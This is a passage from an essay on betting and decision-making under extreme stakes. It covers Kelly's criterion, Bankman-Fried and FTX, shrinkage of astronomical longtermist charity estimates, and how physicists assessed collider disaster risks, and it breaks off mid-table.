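The average keeps rising with the stake, but the median falls beyond 2%. Gamblers who stake 10% have an average of $7.37 only because a few of them become very rich, while most lose nearly everything. Given enough rounds, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule will almost certainly be ahead of one who always stakes a different fixed share, and by as large a factor as you like.

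In Cowen's game, the player has to risk the whole world or nothing. A gambler following Kelly would refuse, because the game doesn't allow a stake of 2%. A civilisation with fifty independent planets could stake 2% by risking one of them.

The economist Paul Samuelson spent years denying that Kelly's result tells everyone how to bet. He called the idea a fallacy in a 1971 paper and explained the point again in 1979, in an article written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He accepted the mathematics but objected that being almost certain to end up ahead is not the same as having the best prospects. For someone who values every dollar equally, the rare cases in which bold gamblers make a fortune can matter a great deal, and the 10% stake, with its average of $7.37, is better than the 2% stake. Other people should bet less than Kelly recommends. Someone whose utility is −1 divided by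 their wealth, which makes poverty worse than a logarithm does, should stake about 1%. Kelly's rule is right only for people whose utility is logarithmic or who want the fastest growth for its own sake, however many rounds they play.

So Samuelson's argument shows that Bankman-Fried didn't simply get the mathematics wrong. In December 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he would bet more than Kelly's rule recommends because his utility was closer to linear. Near-linear utility makes sense for a small donor. If other people are already giving billions to the same causes, one more donation hardly changes how much good the next dollar can do. But Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects. Charities can't easily replace a donor like that. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he could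 see ways to spend billions a year extremely effectively, but that people needed to invent more of them before the movement could absorb the money it was going to have. If he was right, the later billions would have done less good than the first.

More recently Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, has argued that economists made a mistake long before Kelly. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) he distinguishes the average across many gamblers who each play once from the average for a single gambler over time. A process is ergodic if the two averages agree. Wealth that multiplies from round to round isn't ergodic, as the two columns of the table show. Peters thinks a person should care about the second average, since they have only one life. When gains and losses multiply, maximising the growth rate gives the same advice as logarithmic utility, so he can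 recommend Kelly's stake without assuming anything about how much people enjoy money.

Suppose 10,000 separate universes each played ten rounds of Cowen's game. About 12 universes would survive, with about 12,200 Earths among them, more than the original 10,000. If all those universes exist, a Benthamite outside them can point to a real gain, but if there is only one universe, its inhabitants will almost certainly end up with nothing.

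Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang answered Peters in the same journal in 2020, denying that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory weights the possible results of a choice by their probabilities, and its axioms don't involve crowds of gamblers or long stretches of time. Economists also knew about logarithmic utility and growth-optimal betting long before Peters, and Samuelson had already objected to treating them as right for everyone.

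The economists have the stronger argument about Cowen's bet. Peters is right that an average over imaginary copies can hide what will happen to the one world we have. But a Benthamite already knows this and still prefers the higher average, and he will want to know why growth over time should matter more to him than total happiness. In a small Copenhagen experiment by David Meder and colleagues (2021), participants became more cautious when gambles multiplied their wealth instead of adding to it. This supports Peters on how people choose, but it doesn't settle how they should choose.

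### Whether this reasoning helped to sink FTX

FTX collapsed ten months after the interview. According to the Associated Press article *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026), the sentencing judge found that customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried had moved customer money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also controlled, while assuring customers their money was safe. A jury convicted him in 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and he is serving 25 years in prison.

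Bankman-Fried has argued ever since that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone and was only short of cash. Part of this is plausible. Molly White reports in her newsletter that some of FTX's investments, particularly a stake in the AI company Anthropic, did well after the collapse and helped substantially to repay customers. But according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the appeals judges held in June 2026 that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, however strongly he believed he could return it. In September he asked the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) says he objects that the trial judge let prosecutors suggest large losses but didn't let him show that customers were repaid. The petition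 and a request for clemency were still pending in November, according to MEAWW's *Where is Caroline Ellison now*.

Lewis Kaplan, the judge at Bankman-Fried's trial, thought his attitude to risk was relevant, though the courts did not have to decide whether it led to the fraud. In a reporter's account of the sentencing, which Cowen (2024) reposted in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Kaplan describes Bankman-Fried as somebody who would stake "the continued existence of life on earth" on a coin flip. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, had testified that Bankman-Fried talked to her about a coin flip like this.

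Aaronson makes the fullest case for a connection in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, a blog post from the week after the collapse. He is a computer scientist who taught at MIT while Bankman-Fried was a student there. He thinks that Bankman-Fried explicitly advocated valuing money linearly, seems to have run his businesses that way, and so probably helped create the conditions for what followed. If he could have advised Bankman-Fried in 2013, Aaronson would have tried to persuade him to value money logarithmically, or at least by some function that makes $1 billion in hand better than a 50% chance of $15 billion.

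Several of Aaronson's readers thought this was far too complicated. One blamed hype, greed and stupidity, and another was 95% sure that FTX was a plain scam, with effective altruism as a front. Aaronson replied that Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to give money away, had donated consistently since his first job, and had slept on a beanbag chair in the office. He also asked why someone who only wanted luxury would keep risking everything after getting rich. Some of this evidence looks weaker now because the appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had spent customers' money on real estate, though he could still have been sincere about charity.

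Another reader argued that the fraud was wrong even by utilitarian standards, because it damaged public trust and the reputation of effective altruism. In Aaronson's example, the $15 billion gamble is worth $7.5 billion if money is valued linearly, far more than the safe $1 billion. If losing also costs other people $11 billion, as FTX's collapse did, the gamble is still worth $2 billion. The safe option is better only if losing does more than a further $2 billion of damage to trust and reputation. Someone who counts the lost deposits but forgets this damage will choose the gamble, and Yudkowsky expects people to leave out such harms.

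Risk neutrality could well explain why Alameda made such large bets. It explains the fraud less well, because a risk-neutral trader can bet everything he owns without touching anyone else's deposits or lying about them. Kaplan gave a more ordinary explanation at the sentencing, one that could apply to a person with any utility function. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, he said that Bankman-Fried had known he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet" about his chances of getting away with it.

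Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried did not think rules against lying and stealing could be justified within utilitarianism. That bears more directly on the fraud than his views on coin flips. If she was right, he resembled the people Yudkowsky worried about after the collapse, who throw away the rules because they trust their own calculations. Yet he followed a flat rule about meat. He told Cowen that he had nothing against eating animals that had lived happy lives, but he ate no meat at all because working out at every meal how the animal had lived took too much thought. He had tried for six months to cut down gradually and failed, and he found the flat rule much easier to keep.

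## Charity estimates that come out astronomically large

Bankman-Fried wanted to make money to give away. Many effective altruists think the best gifts are those that make human extinction less likely, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Longtermism is the view that people should choose mainly by effects on the far future. The most extreme form of the argument for such gifts requires only a tiny chance that they will work.

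Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post by the philosopher David Thorstad, quotes a version by a blogger who calls himself Bentham's Bulldog. It uses Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives, which assumes that our descendants settle much of the reachable universe and run minds on computers. The blogger gives this figure only a 0.01% chance of being right:

- Expected future lives: 10⁵² × 0.0001 = 10⁴⁸
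- Cut in the risk of extinction: 1 part in 10²⁰
- Expected lives gained: 10⁴⁸ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10²⁸

That is more than a billion billion times the number of people alive today, so no ordinary charity seems able to compete. But nobody knows whether a gift cuts the risk by one part in 10²⁰. If the true cut is one part in 10⁶⁰, the gain is a trillionth of a life. The journalist Dylan Matthews raised this objection in 2015. He doubted that anyone could tell a reduction of 10⁻¹⁷ from one with dozens more zeros. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied that people worried about AI generally agree with Matthews and rarely use the argument he criticized.

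The same arithmetic makes ordinary charity look astronomically valuable. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas 2013), which MIRI funded, considers the possibility that saving lives in poor countries helps the world economy grow and so brings forward the settlement of space. On one model, each year of delay puts about one galaxy in 6.3 billion permanently out of reach. If a country of 100 million people changes the date of settlement by a month in total, each person accounts for one 1.2-billionth of a year, and saving a life, for about $1,000, preserves 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the future. With 10⁴⁸ expected lives at stake, this is worth about 10²⁹ lives, or ten times as much as the cut in extinction risk.

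Kaas still expects work aimed directly at safety to do more. On these figures, a million dollars would only have to lower the risk by more than about 10⁻¹⁶ to beat the same money spent on saving lives. But the donor now has to compare two tiny effects, and multiplying both by 10⁴⁸ does not show which is larger.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A donor who can't check every project might ask analysts to estimate the value of each and then fund the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that this donor should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if the analysts' errors average out to zero across all the projects. The top project probably ranked first partly because the analysts overestimated it.

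Suppose three projects are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, it will be too high by about 2, according to a textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

The disappointment is smaller when some projects really are better than others, though it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values of the three projects are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. The donor still picks the best project 73% of the time.

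If all the estimates are equally noisy, the donor should expect less from the top-ranked project than its estimate suggests, but has no reason to choose another. If some estimates are noisier than others, the project with the highest one can be the wrong choice. A commenter under Muehlhauser's article illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One has an exact label that reads 50. The labels on the other nine are wrong by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than the exactly labelled box holds. Astronomical estimates of a project's value are likely to be the least reliable.

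### Pulling a rough estimate back

Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar, makes a related argument in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He doesn't directly mention the optimizer's curse, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out. He criticizes people who rank options by estimated value without asking how good the estimates are. By their reasoning, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit would have to let the child drown if they wildly guessed that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

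His remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, does this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average on the site. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97. One with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70 and ranks higher, as it should. Pulling a noisy estimate towards the prior is called shrinkage.

For charities, Karnofsky uses a formula that Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out for him. Let m be the true value of an action. Before seeing an estimate, the donor's probabilities for m follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate is X, and its error follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. By Bayes's rule, the donor's new probability density for m is proportional to

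e^(−m²/2) × e^(−(X − m)²/2s²)

This is another bell curve, and its mean is the value of m that makes m²/2 + (X − m)²/2s² as small as possible. Setting the derivative, m − (X − m)/s², to zero gives

m = X/(1 + s²)

When s is close to zero, the donor can take the estimate almost literally. Karnofsky then considers an estimate so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, and sets s equal to X. The adjusted value becomes X/(1 + X²):

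| Estimate, X | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

Once the estimate X exceeds 1, raising it makes the action less attractive. This gives a donor a reason to refuse Pascal's mugger, since promising more makes the offer worse. It also shows why discounting an estimate heavily may not be enough. Someone who thinks an estimate of one million has a 99.99% chance of being worthless still values the action at 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives a value of about a millionth.

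The adjusted value falls only because the error is assumed to grow with the estimate. If s stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be X/2 and would keep rising with X. Karnofsky said that he trusted his intuitions more than his formal framework, and that he could not usefully state his own prior for charities. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, commented that Karnofsky had found a fault in how people calculate expected value, not in maximising it.

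### Priors with fatter tails

Ord also doubted that a bell curve was the right prior for cases like Pascal's mugging, and Kaas develops this objection. On a bell curve, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is roughly 10²² times less likely than the mean, and a charity has only about a one in hundreds of billions chance of being seven standard deviations above the median. A donor who starts with this prior has nearly ruled out an extraordinary charity before looking at any evidence. Yet some charities are extraordinary, and Kaas quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who says that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones.

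Under a fat-tailed prior, extreme values become rarer much more slowly. In Kaas's example, every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and the chance of saving more than X falls in proportion to X^−1.5. One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Charities in the second group do a hundred times as much good but are a thousand times rarer, so the evidence for them needs to be only ten times as strong to make up the difference.

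How much this prior shrinks an estimate depends on how wrong the estimate might be. Errors in very large estimates are easier to describe as factors than as amounts, and errors that are equally likely to make a guess ten times too high or ten times too low don't cancel out when averaged. Russell points out that the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is greater than the middle number; it is nearly four times as large.

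Suppose the logarithm of the estimate has an error that follows a bell curve, and someone estimates that a project will save 10²⁸ lives per million dollars. With Kaas's prior, the adjusted figures are as follows:

| One standard deviation of error | Adjusted estimate, in lives |
|---|---|
| A factor of 10 | about 5 × 10²⁵ |
| A factor of 1,000 | about 2 × 10⁸ |
| A factor of 100,000 | about 100 |

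If the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10, the fat-tailed prior divides it by about 200. It divides larger estimates by the same amount, so doubling the estimate still doubles the adjusted value, and Karnofsky's conclusion fails. Kaas is right that a bell curve is too sceptical. But an estimate built from guesses about distant galaxies and the next billion years could easily be wrong by a factor of 100,000, and a fat-tailed prior hardly helps when the estimate is that uncertain.

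A donor could choose a prior with an even fatter tail, in which the chance of doing more than X units of good falls more slowly than 1/X. The expected value of a charity the donor knows nothing about would then be infinite, and the donor would again be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky rejects such priors for that reason, but Kaas doesn't think avoiding strange decisions is enough to justify a prior.

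Kaas's strongest example doesn't depend on astronomical numbers. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once every hundred million years, so the risk in any century is about one in a million. A search programme that cost roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact. Assuming ten billion people at risk, Kaas counts this as 10,000 expected lives at $10,000 each, compared with about $1,000 per life for the best international aid. A donor only has to value humanity's whole future at about ten times the lives of everyone now alive for the search to be competitive.

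Karnofsky could accept this example. Nick Beckstead, who had discussed these questions with him, commented under Kaas's post that reducing global catastrophic risks was already one of GiveWell's priorities. As Beckstead understood it, Karnofsky objected only to using speculative calculations to prove that such work was the best cause.

### When every century is equally dangerous

Even a donor who knows exactly how much a project cuts the risk can overestimate what survival is worth. Thorstad shows this with a simple model in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022). Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

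v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity does survive it, this century is worth v and the later ones are worth v(1 − r)/r in expectation, which adds up to v/r. The gain from the cut is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk adds 0.5v to the value of the future, whatever r is. If r is 20%, the value rises from 4v to 4.5v, and if r is 1%, it rises from 99v to 99.5v. A higher risk gives the donor more to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only v, the value of one century.

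The blogger's cut of 10⁻²⁰ is an absolute change in probability, so in this model it is worth 10⁻²⁰ × v/r. If a century contains ten billion lives and the risk is 20%, that is half a billionth of a life.

Longtermists often reply that the risk is unusually high now and will fall if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk drops to q from next century onwards, surviving this century is worth v/q, and the gain becomes f × (r/q) × v. A drop from 20% to 0.002% would make every cut in this century's risk 10,000 times as valuable as it was in the constant-risk model. But if the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries, humanity would have to survive another nineteen after this one, and the multiplier would shrink to about 145.

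The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, and objects that Thorstad's paper treated it as enough to show that the hypothesis is probably false. If a donor gives 1% credence to the 10,000-fold gain and otherwise expects constant risk, the cut is still worth about 101 times fv. Chappell is right about the arithmetic. Bentham's Bulldog had already allowed a 99.99% chance that Bostrom's number was wrong and still got 10²⁸ lives.

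Thorstad answered in December 2025, in the Reflective Altruism post, that longtermists can't make a strong case just by assigning a small credence to an unsupported claim. The largest estimates require the risk to be startlingly high today, to fall within a few centuries by a factor of 10,000 or more, and then to stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason why the probability of all this should be near 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. With a one-in-a-million credence in this scenario, the 10,000-fold gain adds only 1% to the expected value of reducing the risk.

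He compares it to a future in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that future a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. People can invent any number of such futures, and since most of them exclude one another, most must be extremely improbable.

In the comments, Chappell replied that a time of perils is far more credible than endless carols, and that Thorstad had no right to treat his own priors as the default. Chappell also denied arguing for any particular probability. Another commenter, David Mathers, argued for taking the hypothesis more seriously because people generally don't want to die. That may remain true for millions of years, so they will probably try to reduce the risk, whereas nobody is likely to spend that long working towards compulsory carols.

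This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but the largest estimates depend on an extraordinary improvement. With a risk of 1% per century, the chance of lasting a million years is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even at 0.1%, it is about one in 22,000.

Thorstad also objects that longtermists repeatedly rely on small credences, for instance about the size of future populations and about disputed moral theories. If a dozen independent claims each have a 1% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 10⁻²⁴, which reduces 10²⁸ lives to an expected 10,000. One could offset this by positing a larger future, and Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a one in a trillion chance of 2^(1 quadrillion) happy minds would be worth far more than Bostrom's 10⁵². But a donor who accepts this reasoning has no reason to use Bostrom's figure, and will have to abandon the new one as soon as somebody names a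 larger one.

### Tarsney's model

Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) examines a different worry, that later events may wipe out whatever a gift achieves. He compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction over the next thousand years with spending it on helping people now. He cautiously assumes the gift lowers the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A rough calculation shows how low this is. Ten billion people working 2,000 hours a year for a thousand years would put in 2 × 10¹⁶ hours. If all that work could lower the risk by only one percentage point, 40,000 hours of it would lower the risk by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

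Tarsney then supposes that each year has some chance, k, of an event that cancels the gift's effect. A later disaster might destroy the civilisation that the gift saved, or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might have taken their place.

In one version of the model, civilisation stays the same size and each year is worth v. The expected gain is then 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × v/k, which has the same form as Thorstad's result. When v is eight billion good years of life, the gift does more good than a health programme that provides 10,000 such years only if k is below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Tarsney's own threshold is similar, at a little over one in a hundred million per year, and few people could be confident that history is that stable.

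In the other version, people eventually spread through space at a fixed speed. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, so the sum over future years contains the integral of t³e^(−kt), which is 6/k⁴. Reducing k tenfold therefore multiplies the gain by 10,000 instead of 10, at least until people run out of stars to reach. The gift can then compete even if k is around one in 10,000 per year.

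A donor doesn't know which version is closer to the truth. Suppose they are 99.9% sure that civilisation will stay the same size and that k is one in 10,000. If they are right, the gift provides 1.6 expected years of life, a terrible use of a million dollars. They assign the other 0.1% probability to expansion into space with k at one in 100,000. If expansion breaks even with the health programme when k is one in 10,000, the gift is worth 100 million years at this lower k. Weighted by 0.1%, that is still 100,000 years, ten times what the health programme provides. Nearly all the gift's expected value comes from a future the donor thinks almost certainly won't happen.

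Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. But he adds that, on some widely held views about the future, most of the expected value comes from those improbable payoffs. Longtermists then have to defend claims about the future that are plausible but far from obvious, or accept a kind of fanaticism.

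Some defenders think the probabilities are not so small. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Reflective Altruism quotes, suggest that spending $1 billion on carefully chosen projects would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. They compare this with the one in a million risk of death on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which people sensibly reduce by wearing a helmet.

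Like Yudkowsky's defence of small donations to large projects, this answers the worry that a single gift is unlikely to make a difference. But pooling money helps the donor in the example above much less. A thousand gifts might lower the risk of extinction a thousand times as much as one, but they don't make it more likely that the survivors will settle the galaxy and keep it.

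## Particle colliders and the chance that the safety argument is wrong

Donors who doubt an astronomical estimate shrink it towards their prior. The same kind of doubt raises a very low estimate of the chance of a disaster. If physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth, the chance that they made a mistake is probably much larger than that, and allowing for it makes the experiment look more dangerous.

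Physicists have had to assess this risk for two machines. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, smashed gold nuclei together. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, collides protons and lead nuclei at higher energies. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, describes how alarm over RHIC grew in 1999. The physicist Frank Wilczek publicly dismissed the idea that the collider might make black holes, but mentioned hypothetical particles called strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the media took up the story. Brookhaven's director asked four scientists, including Wilczek, to investigate.

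### Three ways to destroy the Earth

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three possibilities:

- Black holes: a collision might squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to make a black hole, which would swallow the planet. Even on assumptions that favoured this, gravity at RHIC was too weak by a factor of about 10²².
- Vacuum decay: empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent collision could then start a bubble of a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
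- Strangelets: ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks, and a strangelet would contain strange quarks as well. If it had a negative charge, it would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole Earth.

The committee spent the most time on strangelets, small lumps of strange matter that were a particular concern in collisions of heavy nuclei. A disaster could happen only if strange matter was stable, strangelets lasted long enough and had negative charge, and a collision produced one. The committee considered each of these unlikely. But physicists couldn't reliably calculate how strange matter behaves, so the committee also looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally.

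### What cosmic rays can rule out

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting one another for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions of iron nuclei at RHIC's energies have happened close enough that a resulting bubble of vacuum decay would have reached us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If iron is a fair substitute for gold, the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay is therefore below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

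For strangelets, the committee used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect its iron-rich surface:

- Iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times, mostly at energies far below RHIC's.
- Most strangelets would break up before coming to rest. Allowing a factor of a million for this leaves 10²² useful collisions.
- The Moon is still there, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet is probably below about 10⁻²² per collision.
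- Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, that makes 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out a gap in arguments of this kind. RHIC's beams met head-on, so a strangelet might have come out almost at rest. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so if strangelets always moved with the centre of the collision, any produced there would fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up.

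Dar and his co-authors therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and blow them up. Astronomers see at most about five exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, which limits the risk from RHIC to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. But Jaffe and colleagues found that this argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might last long enough to start growing at RHIC, yet decay in space long before a star could form around it.

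The bounds depend heavily on which natural collisions count as a fair comparison. The last column multiplies each one by the six billion people then alive:

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Upper bound on expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
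| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 1 | 6 billion |

The committee preferred the first row because its members expected strangelets to be more likely at lower energies and thought iron was heavy enough. In the last row, the Moon's survival provides no reassurance.

### A small bound multiplied by everyone

The physicist Adrian Kent introduced this multiplication into the debate in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad for anyone who isn't attracted to risk, so the exploding-stars bound could not by itself show that the machine was safe. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd".

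The figure of 120 is an upper bound rather than a forecast. As Kent stresses, the true risk could still be zero, which is what current theory implies. An expected-utility calculation needs a probability, and the cosmic-ray evidence only gives a maximum for it. But if that maximum is the only evidence offered, people have to ask whether they would accept a risk that high.

The assessors had not asked this question. Dar and his co-authors wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their upper bound, that would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the committee's review said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee removed this claim and wrote that it was not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government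 had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version.

Kent describes an older case in which somebody did name a limit. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic-bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem at the time, suspected Compton had made the number up.

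### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN commissioned its own reviews. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) found no basis for any conceivable threat. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) agreed in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth alone had already been equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes.

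By then black holes were the main worry, because some theories with extra dimensions allowed the LHC to make tiny ones. CERN gave three arguments that they would be harmless. First, physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost instantly, although nobody had observed this directly. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge either, since both processes depend on similar physics. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, yet both still exist. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, they might pass through the Earth, but very dense stars would stop them. Any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, use the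 same kind of evidence to assess a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

The main text of CERN's 2008 review gives no probability of disaster. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the CERN review, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a number like that literally. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The physicists' calculation gives P(X|A), the probability of disaster if they are right. The probability that matters is

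P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the calculation gives one in a billion, one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and a disaster has a one in a thousand chance if this one is. Then:

- Argument sound: 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 ≈ 10⁻⁹
- Argument flawed: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶
- Total: about 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times what the physicists calculated, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in their argument. Replacing the calculated one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would only reduce the total to 1.000 × 10⁻⁶. Once the calculated probability is small enough, reducing it further makes almost no difference. The only way to lower the risk much more is to become surer that the argument is sound, or that a disaster would be unlikely even if it weren't.

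This doesn't make every small probability suspect. Ord and his co-authors borrow Yudkowsky's point that nobody could run a lottery without being able to predict probabilities below one in a million. A lottery's organisers understand exactly how the draw works and can check their odds against many results.

They also consider the objection that their own paper might be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the physicists' estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that readers should use one in a million instead, the average is about one in ten million, which is still about 100 times the physicists' estimate.

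### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and his co-authors divide possible mistakes into errors of calculation, of modelling and of background theory. Their statistics mostly come from other fields:

- Biomedical journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. One statistical model put the rate at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.
- In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose.
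- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

Physicists who know that the world is at stake may be more careful, but high stakes haven't always prevented mistakes. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had overlooked how lithium-7 would react. The exploding-stars argument for RHIC's safety has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Kent's published paper mistakenly doubled the committee's highest bound, and he didn't correct it until 2015.

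A general error rate still overstates the danger, because many errors would not matter. If the bound on vacuum decay were wrong by a factor of a million, it would be 2 × 10⁻³⁰ instead of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The errors to worry about are those that would mean the argument no longer shows that the risk is small.

Ord and his co-authors think that Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a flaw in the safety argument after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's fairly late formation. They reasoned that if disasters were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours. They concluded that the chance of a collider causing such a disaster is at most 10⁻¹² a year.

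Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction contains "a fundamental error". If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting four billion years is the same whenever it formed. The date of the Earth's formation is therefore no evidence about the rate. So the correction that Ord and his co-authors describe may itself be wrong, which supports their point about experts. The white dwarfs are better evidence than the Earth, since people here would still exist if those stars had vanished.

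### If the argument is flawed

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. Ord and his co-authors illustrate its importance by supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster must then stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that CERN's review should not be the final word.

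But setting it as high as 0.15% also needs an argument. Here is the earlier example again, with a one in a billion calculation and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion |
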